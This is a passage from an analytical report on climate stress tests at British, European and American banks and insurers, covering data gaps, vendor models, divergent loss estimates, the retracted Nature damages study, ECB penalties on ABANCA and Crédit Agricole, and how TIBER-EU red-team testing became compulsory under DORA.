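Anil Kashyap saw the submissions as a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, and *It's the risk management, stupid!* (Kashyap, 2022) describes how effort varied a good deal within single firms. One bank carefully allowed for the end of the government's flood reinsurance scheme in 2039 but modelled nothing about heat, windstorms or coastal erosion. Another firm studied four physical hazards for its commercial property loans and ignored them across its wholesale business. This may be the thin work that the model predicts, with firms stopping when further analysis was no longer worth the effort to them. It could equally reflect missing data or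 a shortage of skilled staff, and we can't tell which from the submissions alone.

### What can replace a penalty

In the model, only better feedback improves both candour and effort. If *b* rises from 2 to 4, the firm reports its weakness at any *s* below 0.4, and thorough work becomes worthwhile at *s* = 0 because 4 exceeds 3. Private comparison with peers is the most promising way to provide better feedback. A bank cannot discover on its own that its loss estimate for a customer is a tenth of another lender's, or that its rivals all plan to move into the same green industries.

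CBES participants wanted more detailed feedback than they got. Ranger, Clacher and colleagues (2023) report that at the bank workshop, which all seven lenders attended, the banks asked in particular what lay behind the tenfold spread in loss estimates. Without an explanation, a bank can see that some estimates are wrong but has little to go on in correcting its own.

The comparison probably has to stay private. Kok and colleagues describe the worry that the EU-wide tests become a "beauty contest" in which each bank tries to look sounder than its peers. Some banks at the CBES workshop worried that tougher disclosure rules might lead firms to publish less, because others could hold them to what they had published. In its regular tests, the ECB flags figures that differ sharply from its own models or from those of other banks, and tells the bank to "comply or explain". An exploratory exercise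 could require the explanation without making the bank change its figures. But a benchmark built from banks' answers inherits any bias in them, so if every bank understates its losses, they will all find the comparison reassuring.

A second substitute is to make senior people answer for the work. The Bank of England's questions about committee approval put executives' reputations at stake even though their firms' capital wasn't. This also helps the staff who do the analysis. Banks told Ranger and colleagues that exercises like the CBES give their teams a mandate from the top to demand data and time from the rest of the organisation. But Kashyap concluded from the uneven submissions that the right tone at the top has only a limited effect. Board approval might also make answers less candid, if staff soften bad news before it reaches the directors.

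The third motive is the prospect of later supervision. When the workshop discussed whether banks would keep building their capabilities without another CBES, participants listed net-zero commitments and commercial opportunities among the reasons to continue, but they still called regulation the stick. Some survey respondents said that a lack of direction from the regulator made firms hesitant to build capabilities. Evidence from the rest of Europe also suggests that an exercise works best on firms that already have a motive. *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks*, which covers the 230 largest European banks from 2017 to 2022, found that participants in climate stress tests disclosed more about climate, mainly if they had earlier shown commitment to the issue, faced outside pressure or were more exposed to the risk. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Banks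 Can Be Change Agents in Climate Consciousness*, transparency at these "committed" banks rose by 16% to 18% relative to the others. This measures what banks tell the public, and they may be more or less open with a supervisor.

Scrutiny may change behaviour too. Kok and colleagues found that after the 2016 test, 63 tested banks reduced the average riskiness of their lending, measured by risk weights, by about 4.2 percentage points relative to 69 untested banks. The reduction was larger where the ECB had challenged a bank's figures more intensively. Kok and colleagues controlled for capital ratios to separate the effect of scrutiny from that of higher requirements, but the test did have consequences for capital, and the tested banks were much bigger than the untested ones. The results are encouraging evidence for close questioning, but they don't show that it would work as well without consequences.

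Relying on later supervision brings back the ratchet effect. An authority can soften the conflict by telling firms in advance that it will judge the quality of their work and not the size of their losses. That distinction is clear enough for a bank whose careful model predicts large losses, but not for one that has never collected the addresses of its borrowers' factories, because admitting the gap also means admitting a failure to meet the supervisor's expectations. Here the authority could offer a fixed grace period during which gaps that a firm reports itself don't count against it, but gaps that inspectors later find do. The period would have to be long enough for firms to fix the gaps, and the authority would have to accept that some known weaknesses will remain until it ends.

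## What the exercises revealed about firms' capacity and data

Firms in all three climate exercises reported serious weaknesses even without a grace period, and supervisors found more when they examined the submissions. The ECB's figures are the broadest, covering the 104 banks that answered its questionnaire. About 59% did not yet include climate risk in their internal stress tests. Most of these banks expected to need another one to three years to add it, and more than 30% of all the banks said the pandemic had made the work a lower priority.

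An ECB review published in November 2021 found that only about 25% of banks had run even a one-off climate test. The ECB thinks its 2022 exercise may have prompted some of the progress since then. The evidence is weak, because the two surveys used different questions and the second recorded the banks' position at the end of 2021, just before the exercise began. But banks had seen the methodology in October and may have started to prepare.

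Many of the banks that had a climate stress-testing framework made little use of it. Only 19% used it when deciding whether to grant loans, and around 40% ignored the results when carrying out their business strategy. Most had a process for checking the framework, but in 75% of cases the business area that had built it also did the checking. At 40% of these banks, the internal auditors had no part in reviewing it.

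### Credit models that barely responded

The ECB gave banks sharply different scenarios. By 2050, European output was 7% lower with a delayed transition than with an orderly one, and carbon-intensive industries did much worse than others. A working credit model should therefore have projected more defaults in the industries that shrank the most. But except in mining, the banks' projected default rates hardly differed between industries. The share of each loan that banks expected to lose after a default also changed little in the scenario with no new climate policy, even though physical damage reduced output there.

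Of the 41 banks that made projections, the ECB considered about 10% relatively advanced. These banks modelled the direct effect of a carbon price on a borrower's costs and the indirect effects through the wider economy, and they used actual data on their large borrowers. Another 10% or so used no climate factors, so their projected losses came only from ordinary economic and financial variables. Among the rest, the carbon price was often the only climate variable. Banks did better with the three-year scenario because their existing models were built for about that length of time.

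In the flood scenario, the banks' projected loan-to-value ratios did not always differ clearly between medium-risk and high-risk districts, even though the ECB had prescribed a 19% fall in home prices in the former and a 45% fall in the latter. Suppose a bank has lent €80,000 against a home worth €100,000. After a 19% fall, the loan is about 99% of the home's value, so the bank could still just about recover its money by selling the home. After a 45% fall, the loan is about 145% of the home's value, and a sale would not cover it. This was a simpler problem, because applying the price falls required no climate science, only the addresses of the homes and the ECB's figures.

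British firms were also better at organising for climate risk than at measuring it. The Bank of England found that most had made good progress in giving senior managers responsibility for it, setting up committees and sending them reports. But banks struggled to assign their large corporate customers to the right industries, and few looked at physical hazards other than inland floods and tropical cyclones.

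Many insurers estimated share prices with models that ignored companies' debt. If a company has assets worth £100 million and debts of £60 million, its shareholders' stake is worth £40 million. A 20% fall in the value of the assets would halve that stake to £20 million. A model that applied the same 20% fall to the share price would understate the shareholders' loss by more than half.

Some of these weaknesses were avoidable. In every area the ECB assessed, at least some banks did satisfactory work, so others could presumably have done better with the data and methods available in 2022.

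### Dependence on outside vendors

The Bank of England reported that few British banks had built their own climate models and that many relied on the same small number of outside suppliers. In the ECB's exercise, banks used commercial data providers for emissions figures. Most of the six American banks also worked with vendors. For physical risk, some used a catastrophe model, which simulates a large number of storms, floods or fires and estimates the damage from each. For transition risk, vendors supplied emissions data, extra scenario variables and estimates of how a carbon price would affect companies' accounts.

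The Federal Reserve noted that the American banks could not fully check the models they had bought from vendors, partly because they could not back-test them. Back-testing means comparing a model's past predictions with what later happened, and nobody can yet do that for a prediction about hurricanes in the climate of 2050. Some of the banks wanted to develop more models in-house, while others planned to keep using vendors.

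The CBES provides some evidence that uncritical use of vendor models made losses look too small. A large proportion of general insurers could not set their models to the rainfall, sea level and other physical conditions the Bank of England had prescribed. Insurers that could modify the models to fit the scenario more closely typically projected much larger losses. Some added hazards the vendor had left out, such as storm surges on Britain's west coast. The insurers that could modify the models may also have had riskier business, which would explain part of the difference. But Bank staff found that insurers as a group had understated UK flood risk, which suggests the models were at least partly responsible.

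### Missing data and the estimates that replaced them

A table in *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's 2024 report, groups banks' reported data gaps under four subjects. The last column below adds examples from the rest of the report of how banks coped.

| Subject | What banks lacked | How some banks coped |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings securing loans | Location, floor area, number of floors, materials, age, renovations, energy ratings, retrofitting costs | Used vendors' regional or national default values |
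| Insurance | Type and level of cover, deductibles, rebuilding costs | Made assumptions based on lending standards or samples of policies |
| Transition risk | Borrowers' emissions and how they manage the transition | Estimated emissions from industry averages or statistical models |
| Infrastructure | Critical infrastructure, flood defences, local resilience | Left out indirect effects, as the Federal Reserve allowed |

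The assumptions banks used in place of missing data could distort the results in ways that were easy to miss. Most banks assumed that homes in official high-risk flood zones had federal flood insurance. Some had no data on homes outside those zones and assumed that none were insured. When the Federal Reserve then asked what would happen if all insurance disappeared, some banks found that little would change, because they had already assumed that cover was low. Someone who saw only the final figures might have concluded that insurance hardly mattered, when the small change reflected the banks' lack of data.

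Emissions were the clearest case in which different substitutes for missing data gave different figures. Companies divide their emissions into Scope 1, which come directly from their own operations, Scope 2, which come from the energy they buy, and Scope 3, which come from the rest of their supply chain and from customers using their products. Scope 3 has 15 components, and many companies do not publish it. In the ECB's exercise, banks gave widely different figures for the same companies, especially for Scope 3, and commercial data providers also disagreed with one another. Scope 3 made up the largest part of emissions in most of the industries covered, so the lack of consistent figures left a large gap in the ECB's measure of how carbon-intensive banks' lending was.

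Differences like these can reverse a judgement about a borrower. Suppose two banks use different sources to estimate the emissions for which a manufacturer would bear a carbon tax, directly or through suppliers' prices. The first bank's figure is 500,000 tonnes a year and the second's is 2 million. At €100 a tonne, the tax would add €50 million or €200 million to the manufacturer's annual costs. If its profit before the tax is €120 million a year, it would stay profitable by the first bank's estimate but lose money by the second's.

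Banks also lacked reliable energy ratings for buildings. European energy performance certificates grade buildings from A, the most efficient, down to G. In the ECB's exercise, 65% of banks had to estimate these grades from proxies, often a building's year of construction or its energy costs. Even so, banks could not assign a grade to 13% of the property securing their loans. Small errors in a grade can matter a lot for an individual loan. In the CBES, banks assumed that homes would become unsellable if their owners could not improve them beyond F or G. In the early-action scenario, the Bank of England found a loss rate of about 36% on mortgages for these homes. These mortgages made up less than 1% of mortgage lending, so their effect on total losses was small.

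Some of the missing information was already in the firms' own files. American banks often had details of borrowers' insurance but had not recorded them consistently enough to add them up. As part of the CBES, general insurers considered seven hypothetical lawsuits, for example over misleading claims that a product was environmentally friendly, and estimated which of their policies would pay out. Several struggled because they could not easily sort their policies by contract wording and the customer's industry. A firm can fix gaps in its own records by itself, but it can't record a customer's emissions accurately until the customer measures them. Both appear in the reports as data gaps, but a supervisor could reasonably expect a firm to fix its own records much sooner.

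### How far firms disagreed about the same borrowers

The tenfold spread in CBES estimates for shared customers is a sign of immature methods. It also lets supervisors work out a minimum error without knowing the true value. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of ten, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) or more. The same check works for AI evaluations if several teams test the same model.

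Bank of England staff also estimated how much the disagreement affected total losses on these shared customers. They took the highest loss rate that any bank had projected for each company and applied it to every bank lending to that company. In the early-action scenario, this raised total losses to 2.3 times the figure the banks had submitted. Applying the lowest rate instead reduced them to about a fifth of the submitted figure.

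Some of the disagreement had causes other than poor methods. Banks made different loans to the same company, and a lender with a claim on a factory will lose less in a default than one without. They also judged differently whether a company would carry out its plans to cut emissions, and better software won't settle that. But the Bank of England expected the differences to narrow as banks applied what they had learned, so it evidently thought method explained a good part of them.

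The American results had a similar problem, with banks disagreeing about the same borrowers. For each company, the Federal Reserve measured how much a bank's estimated probability of default rose in the net-zero scenario compared with current policies, using the year with the largest gap. Banks' estimates of this increase differed by more than one percentage point for over 20% of loans to shared borrowers, and by more than five points for almost 6%. The average default probability on corporate loans was about 0.3 points higher in the net-zero scenario, so for many borrowers the banks' disagreement was much larger than the average effect.

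Suppose two banks each hold £100 billion of identical loans, but one bank's model projects losses of 0.5% (£0.5 billion) and the other's projects 5% (£5 billion). If a capital rule made each bank hold capital equal to its own projection, the second bank would need £4.5 billion more for the same risk. It could avoid this by adopting the first bank's model, without changing its loans. Banks would therefore have a strong reason to choose the model with the lowest projected losses, and the changes they made to their models before the EU's 2016 stress test suggest that some would.

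Across banks' whole corporate loan portfolios, the gap was much smaller than tenfold, with the highest loss rate in the CBES typically only about twice the lowest. One likely reason is that a bank overestimates losses on some loans and underestimates them on others, so some of the errors cancel out in the total. The banks also lent to different companies, so this comparison mixes real differences in risk with differences in method. A rule based on portfolio totals would therefore be less arbitrary than one based on individual loans. But even a twofold gap would be hard to defend, because on £100 billion of loans it could mean £2 billion of capital for one bank and £4 billion for another.

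### Which way the errors ran

Disagreement between estimates shows that some are wrong, but not whether they are too high or too low. Bank staff tried to find out by reworking parts of the CBES submissions, and their figures were higher than those submitted in all three of the main areas they tested.

The largest correction was to UK general insurance. Insurers projected that average yearly losses would be around 50% higher by the end of the scenario with no additional action. Bank of England staff thought the increase could be up to four times as large. An insurer that now pays out £100 million in an average year would then pay out £150 million on the firms' projection and about £300 million, or twice as much, on the staff's upper figure.

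Staff also estimated that life insurers' investment losses could be about 50% higher than the insurers had submitted, both in the late-action scenario and in the one with no additional action. Correcting some of the gaps in banks' modelling would have raised their loss rates on corporate loans by 40% in the scenario with no additional action.

The correction for banks changed the ranking of the scenarios. In the banks' own figures, climate risk more than doubled loss rates in the late-action scenario but raised them by only a little over 50% when governments did nothing. A board that relied on these figures might have concluded that unchecked warming would cost its bank less. After the correction, total losses in the two scenarios were about the same, even though the worst damage from warming would come after the scenario ended.

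Some of the staff figures were bound to be higher because they used more cautious assumptions. The correction for banks is more persuasive because it addressed gaps the banks had acknowledged. That correction and the larger losses at insurers that had adapted their vendor models suggest that the submissions tended to understate physical risk.

### Why the headline losses are weak measures of risk

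In the CBES, banks' projections implied about £110 billion of extra losses over 30 years in the late-action scenario. In the ECB's exercise, 41 banks projected losses of around €70 billion.

The British figure is the banks' projected losses minus the losses Bank of England staff estimated for a hypothetical world without climate risk. About 40% of the extra losses came in the first five years after governments acted, or roughly £9 billion a year across seven banks. The Bank concluded that banks and insurers could bear the costs of the transition without a substantial effect on their capital.

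This conclusion depends on estimates that the Bank considered very uncertain. Freezing the balance sheets probably made the estimated losses too high, while leaving out trading losses made them too low. Nobody knows how far these errors offset each other, so the £110 billion figure can't be used to judge whether banks have enough capital.

The ECB was more definite and said that its €70 billion significantly understated the risk. It gave four reasons:

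- **Mild scenarios.** No recession accompanied the climate shocks. In the three-year transition scenario, the EU economy still grew by 7.4%, compared with 10.5% in the baseline. Ordinary stress tests assume a broad and lasting downturn.
- **Weak data and models.** Banks were still at an early stage and captured climate factors only crudely.
- **No supervisory adjustments.** The ECB added no overlays to the banks' figures.
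- **Narrow coverage.** About two-thirds of the 41 banks' exposures were out of scope.

The missing recession is probably the most important of these, because borrowers who could survive a flood or a carbon tax in a growing economy may not survive one after losing their customers. The narrow coverage clearly lowers the total, but multiplying by three would not correct it, since the excluded exposures may be more or less vulnerable than the rest. Weak models could cause errors in either direction, but the ECB's finding that they barely reacted to the shocks suggests that they mostly made projected losses too low.

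Two factors may have raised the €70 billion total. Most banks ignored insurance and public disaster relief in the drought and heat scenario, and the ECB acknowledged that this probably overstated their losses there. The total also combines losses from three separate scenarios (a sudden rise in the carbon price, floods across Europe and a heatwave), so it is not an estimate of what banks would lose in any one of them. On balance, the ECB is probably right that the figure is too low, but there is no good way to say by how much.

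The Federal Reserve published average default probabilities but no total loss. For the physical risk module, it left one of the six banks out of most of the analysis because that bank's method differed too much from the others'. Among the remaining five, the most severe version of the Northeast hurricane raised the average default probability by about 0.4 percentage points for commercial property loans and 0.1 points for home loans. The hazards that banks chose themselves raised it by about 2.6 and 1.1 points, respectively. The larger effects are unsurprising because most banks had looked for the hazard and region that would do the most damage.

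Rankings within an exercise may be more informative than totals. Banks in the CBES projected losses 30% higher with late action than with early action, and banks in the ECB's exercise also had lower losses in an orderly transition. But the central banks had assumed slower growth in the scenarios with delayed policy, so the results partly reflect that assumption. Findings about where losses would fall seem more useful. In the CBES scenario with no additional action, a tenth of postcode areas accounted for 45% of mortgage losses, and banks and insurers identified broadly the same areas as at risk.

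### When everyone relies on the same input

Widely different answers prove that at least one firm is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because the firms may all have used the same faulty source. All three exercises built on climate scenarios from the NGFS, the central banks' network, and many firms bought models from the same vendors. An error in one of these shared inputs would affect many firms at once, and a supervisor could not find it by comparing the firms' answers.

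A later version of the NGFS scenarios turned out to have this problem. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used historical data from about 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. The NGFS based its updated estimates of economic damage on this paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

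Outside researchers then found that data from Uzbekistan for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the paper's result. The paper had projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell to 23% (Woodward and Ballard, 2025, *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*).

Kotz and his colleagues told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected their data and method. They had already amended the paper in August 2025, lowering its estimate of the economic impact, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They plan to submit a new version for peer review, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors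 retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

The error did not affect the three exercises. The Bank of England and the ECB used scenarios from 2021, and the Federal Reserve ran its pilot in 2023, before the paper came out. The retraction also does not show that climate damage will be small, since losing 23% of world output would still be a catastrophe.

But it does show how the checks that supervisors relied on could miss a shared error. Suppose ten banks had all used the 62% figure, and their projected losses rose in proportion to the assumed damage. Each bank's projected losses would have been about 2.7 times as high as with the 23% figure. The ratio between the highest and lowest estimates would have stayed the same, so comparing the banks would not have revealed the error. A supervisor could reduce this risk by having firms repeat the calculation with a damage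 estimate from an unrelated source.

The paper was retracted about 20 months after publication, even though it had appeared in a leading journal and critics could examine its data. Outsiders can't examine the vendors' proprietary models in the same way.

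## How voluntary and exploratory testing led to binding duties in the European Union

The ECB was able to impose binding duties despite the flaws in the climate exercises' loss figures because the duties concerned other work. It ordered individual banks to identify and document their climate risks, and in November 2025 it announced a financial penalty for a bank that had finished this work late.

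### From a guide to a daily penalty

The legal duty predates the ECB's climate work. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which member states implement in national law, requires banks to have a regular process for identifying all their material risks, meaning those large enough to matter to the bank. In *From concept to delivery*, Frank Elderson (2025), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, treated climate risk as a material risk. He recalled that in 2019 fewer than a quarter of the banks the ECB supervised had demonstrably considered how climate change and the loss of nature affected their risk management.

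In November 2020 the ECB published a guide to what it expected of banks on climate and environmental risks. The guide was not binding, but it applied immediately as a basis for discussion between banks and their supervisors, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes final guide on climate related and environmental risks for banks* (2020). The expectations gained legal force later, in stages.

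| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Guide of expectations | Not binding |
| Early 2021 | Banks assess themselves against the guide and draw up action plans | Request from the supervisor |
| January–July 2022 | Climate stress test, with feedback to each bank | No pass mark, no direct effect on capital |
| 2022 | Thematic review of banks' practices | Findings enter the yearly assessment (SREP) |
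| November 2022 | Deadlines for each bank | Expectations with dates attached |
| From December 2023 | Decisions that threaten daily penalties | Binding on the bank concerned |
| November 2025 and February 2026 | Penalties for two banks | Payable, but open to challenge in court |

The thematic review examined how 107 large banks under the ECB's direct supervision identified and managed climate and environmental risks. The ECB (2022) published the findings on 2 November 2022, reporting that 85% of banks had at least basic practices in most areas but 96% had blind spots in identifying the risks. Each large bank received a letter with its own timetable. As a minimum, the ECB expected banks to fully assess these risks by March 2023 and to include them in their governance, strategy and risk management by the end of that year. Banks had until the end of 2024 to meet the remaining expectations, including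 those on stress testing.

According to Elderson, the ECB took account of what the banks had considered reasonable when it chose these dates. That probably made the timetable easier to defend, but it also gives banks a reason to propose slow timetables in future, which is another example of the ratchet effect.

Some binding requirements came before the daily penalties. As part of its 2022 assessments, the ECB had already imposed qualitative requirements, which cover how a bank manages risk rather than how much capital it holds, on more than 30 banks. In a November 2023 speech, Elderson warned that banks that missed their deadlines would pay a penalty for each day a shortcoming continued (Euronews, 2023). The ECB sent a decision threatening such penalties to the Spanish bank ABANCA on 1 December.

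The ECB issued 28 binding decisions over the March 2023 deadline, 22 of which carried the threat of daily penalties (Elderson, 2025, *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks*). Nine more banks received decisions with that threat over the end-2023 deadline. By February 2026, the ECB had issued one more over the final deadline, bringing the total with that threat to 32 (Elderson, 2026, *Interview with Bloomberg*).

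The ECB can make a non-binding expectation enforceable by writing it into a decision addressed to one bank, as the law firm Jones Day's *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement* describes. Suppose a bank has never checked which of its mortgaged properties are in flood zones. Its supervisor can criticise the omission under the guide, then set a deadline for fixing it in a feedback letter. If the bank misses that deadline, the ECB can order it to finish by a new one and impose a penalty for each day it is late. The bank must obey the order, even though the guide itself is still not binding.

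The ECB distinguishes these payments from sanctions. It can use enforcement measures only while a breach continues, so a bank can stop the payments from growing by delivering the work. The ECB calls its approach an "escalation ladder" but says that escalation isn't automatic and that a serious problem may call for intrusive measures early on.

### The penalties for ABANCA and Crédit Agricole

Only two banks are known to have been penalised for missing a climate deadline. The ECB announced a penalty for ABANCA in November 2025 (ECB, 2025) and one for the French group Crédit Agricole three months later (ECB, 2026).

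| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| New deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Full days in breach | 65 | 75 |
| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day | About €2,890 | About €100,700 |

Both banks had failed to complete an adequate materiality assessment, in which a bank works out which climate and environmental risks could seriously affect it. Crédit Agricole's total penalty was about 40 times ABANCA's, mostly because its daily rate was about 35 times higher. The extra ten days would have raised the total by only 15% at the same daily rate.

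The penalties almost certainly differed mainly because of the size of the banks. The ECB's *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026) lists three factors: how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the average daily turnover of the whole group. The law firm A&L Goodbody reports the same three for ABANCA. The ECB described the seriousness of the two breaches in nearly the same terms, saying that each bank had lacked an appropriate basis for identifying its climate risks. Turnover is therefore the obvious difference, although the ECB gave no formula that outsiders could use to check the amounts.

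Both penalties could have been much larger. The legal limit is 5% of a bank's average daily turnover for each day of the breach, for up to six months, according to the European Parliament's *European Central Bank (ECB): powers to impose sanctions*. ESG Book's *From Bark to Bite* (2026) puts Crédit Agricole's daily rate at roughly 0.1% of turnover, about a fiftieth of the limit. ESG Book sells climate data to banks and has an interest in presenting the penalties as a warning, but its estimate suggests that the ECB was lenient.

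Crédit Agricole told ESG Today that it could not understand a "purely administrative penalty" (*ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*). According to the law firm Peters & Peters, the bank said that it had missed the deadline because the ECB wanted so much detail, and that its models already took climate risk into account. It had also set 2030 emissions targets for ten industries, but a target for cutting the emissions a bank finances doesn't show its supervisor which borrowers a flood or a carbon tax would hurt. The bank also had plenty of time, since the ECB had originally expected this assessment by March 2023, and 75 days after the extended deadline was mid-August 2024.

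The courts could still limit this method of enforcement. A bank can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review a decision, or challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Jones Day thinks the threshold for success in court is high, but that challenges are especially complex when a binding decision is based on non-binding guidance. Central Banking's *Lawsuits looming against ECB’s climate policy, expert says* reported a legal expert's view that some banks might already be suing. Elderson said in February 2026 that one aim of the ECB's current review of its guides is to make it even clearer that they are not legally binding.

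### What became binding, and what happened to capital

The binding duty concerned the quality of a bank's risk assessment. A bank had to review its activities, decide which climate and environmental risks mattered over the short, medium and long term, and document how it had reached that view. It did not have to estimate any particular level of loss. In principle, a bank with few exposed borrowers could comply by showing convincingly that its risks were small, but more than 90% of banks now consider themselves materially exposed, up from half in 2021.

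This kind of duty suits an immature method. Two competent teams' estimates of a bank's losses on a steelmaker may differ by a factor of ten, but a supervisor can still check whether the bank has assessed its steelmakers at all. How thorough the assessment must be is easier to dispute, and this was the main point of Crédit Agricole's complaint.

The ECB also required banks to include climate risk in their internal capital assessments by the end of 2024. In these assessments, each bank estimates how much capital it needs. The ECB did not prescribe how much capital banks should hold for climate risk. In July 2025, Elderson reported that three-quarters of banks still did not cover all their material climate and nature risks in this assessment, and that only a third explicitly included climate in their capital plans.

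The 2022 exercise had no direct effect on capital, as the ECB had promised, but it could affect capital indirectly through SREP scores. In November 2022 the ECB disclosed that the year's supervisory climate exercises had affected the scores of a small number of banks. It did not name the banks or give amounts. Because it referred to the exercises together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the stress test and how much from the thematic review.

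European authorities appear not to have introduced a general capital add-on for climate risk since then. The clearest recent evidence is the plan for the 2027 EU-wide stress test of 63 banks. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2026), intends to include climate risk for the first time, but in a separate module that will not affect the core results. The module will have no direct consequences for the banks, according to Agence Europe's *2027 banking stress test to incorporate climate risk for first time*. So five years after the 2022 exercise, European authorities will still be treating climate loss estimates as exploratory.

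Their caution is understandable. Methods for measuring physical and nature-related risks are "still in their infancy" (Elderson, 2026, *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management*) and probably understate the risks. The ECB can still raise a bank's capital requirement for managing these risks badly, because that does not require a reliable estimate of the bank's climate losses.

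Legislators have meanwhile revised the Capital Requirements Directive to require banks to draw up plans for managing the risks that arise as the economy moves towards climate neutrality by 2050. The ECB planned to discuss these plans informally with banks during 2026 and assess them more formally in 2027. Here too, the law does not fix a capital charge for the risk.

### How much the 2022 exercise contributed

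The ECB had planned most of this sequence before any bank ran one of its scenarios. When the ECB (2020) published its guide, it also announced the self-assessment for 2021, a full review of banks' practices in 2022 with "concrete follow-up measures where needed", and a climate stress test in the same year. The duties that followed were therefore not simply a response to weaknesses the exercise exposed.

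The ECB also knew before the stress test that banks were falling short. *2022 thematic review*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the 2021 self-assessment found no bank close to meeting all the expectations in the guide. The stress test then put figures on some of these weaknesses.

The duty that ABANCA and Crédit Agricole breached is more closely related to the thematic review than to the stress test. Supervisors used the review to check whether banks had identified their own risks, whereas the ECB chose the scenarios for the stress test. The ECB mentions both in its penalty announcements but attributes the "relevant shortcomings" to the review. I would guess banks would have been required to assess material risks at about the same time without the stress test.

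The exercise is more likely to have influenced banks' own stress testing. The share of banks that included climate risk in their stress-testing frameworks rose from 41% in 2022 to 100% by July 2025. The ECB had already asked for this in its 2020 guide, but the exercise made banks practise the task and gave the ECB a baseline. The ECB also published good practices later in 2022 to help banks act on their individual feedback. The Federal Reserve's exercise led to no comparable duties, which is another reason to doubt that an exercise alone is enough to produce binding duties.

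Elderson credits the wider strategy with a large improvement. The ECB graded banks' practices against the same scale in 2022 and at the end of 2024:

| Practices in place | 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Basic | 54% | 17% |
| Emerging | 18% | 22% |
| Leading | 3% | 56% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. A bank counts as "leading" even if it applies a leading practice to only part of its business, and the standard for "leading" dates from 2022. The ECB was also judging its own policy. Still, the share of banks with basic practices or none fell from 79% to 22%, which is too large a drop to attribute to generous grading alone.

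It is harder to say which part of the policy caused the improvement, because banks went through the exercise and received the letters, deadlines and threats within about two years. The threats may have helped, since 20 of the 22 banks that faced a daily penalty over the first deadline delivered an adequate assessment in time. But they also had about a year longer than the ECB had first allowed, and some might have finished anyway. Comparing them with the six banks that received binding decisions without a penalty threat could help to isolate the effect of the threats, though imperfectly, since the ECB may have spared those six because their problems were less serious.

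Since the 2022 exercise, banks have seen that the ECB does not turn projected losses directly into capital charges, so they may be relaxed about reporting large losses in 2027. But they have also seen that weaknesses found in a "learning" year can affect their scores within months and lead to binding orders later, so they may be more guarded about admitting that they lack data.

### TIBER-EU and compulsory cyber testing

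In European cybersecurity rules, by contrast, a voluntary test became the model for a compulsory one. The ECB published the framework for the voluntary test, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018. A red team attacks an organisation with its permission, using the methods of real criminals or hostile states.

Suppose a bank wants to test its payment system. A threat intelligence provider first studies who might attack the bank and how, and may report that a criminal group has been breaking into similar banks with stolen staff passwords. The red team then tries the same approach on the live system. The bank manages the test and its risks, while staff from a public authority monitor it and check that everyone follows the framework. Afterwards, the bank can see how far the red team got and where the bank's defenders failed to notice it.

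According to the current version of the framework (ECB, 2025), the test gives everyone involved an insight into the bank's strengths and weaknesses rather than a "pass or fail". TIBER-EU is not quite an exploratory exercise like the climate ones, because each firm faces an attack designed for it, so there is no common scenario and the results are hard to add up. But it shares their main feature, which is that a firm can do badly without being penalised for the result.

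Authorities across the EU adopted the framework. The unofficial website *DORA TLPT* reports more than 100 tests before the new law took effect, though I treat that figure as approximate.

The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022, and it has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The security firm NVISO's *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025) describes the move from TIBER to threat-led penetration testing as mostly a change in terminology.

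The detailed technical rules came out in June 2025, five months after the law began to apply. According to their first recital, the rules accord with TIBER-EU and mirror its methodology, process and structure (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The ECB had meanwhile revised TIBER-EU to match the new rules (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). In November 2025 it published a guide on using the framework for the large banks it supervises.

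Several things changed on the way from framework to law:

- **Who decides.** Authorities now select the firms that must take the test, and a selected firm can't decline.
- **Working with the defenders.** Purple teaming, in which the attackers and the firm's own defenders go over the attack together, used to be something the ECB encouraged. It is now mandatory.
- **Timing.** The updated framework has stricter timelines, as Law360's *ECB's TIBER-EU 2.0* (2025) notes, on top of the three-year cycle in the law.
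- **Scope of the attacks.** *DORA TLPT* lists a requirement that the scenarios cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. In practice, this means attempts to steal data, to tamper with it and to knock a service offline.

The binding test, like the voluntary one, has no pass mark. The law requires a bank to take the test, and the bank meets that duty even if its defences fail. This seems sensible, because the bank manages the test itself. If a successful attack led to a fine, the bank would have a reason to steer the red team towards its best-defended systems, and the test would reveal less.

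The influence of the earlier work is much better documented here than in the climate case, because the drafters acknowledged it in the regulation. The recital shows where the method came from, but not whether the EU would have made such tests compulsory without TIBER-EU. The EU might well have done so, with a method that had been tried less in practice.

### What the two cases share

In both cases, the authorities made the work compulsory but set no pass mark. A bank has to assess its climate risks properly, and a selected firm has to undergo a realistic attack. Setting no pass mark let the ECB enforce a climate duty while its loss estimates were still unreliable. It also limits what the duty can achieve, because a bank can document a serious risk well and keep running it. Supervisors then need other powers, such as capital requirements, to make the bank address it.

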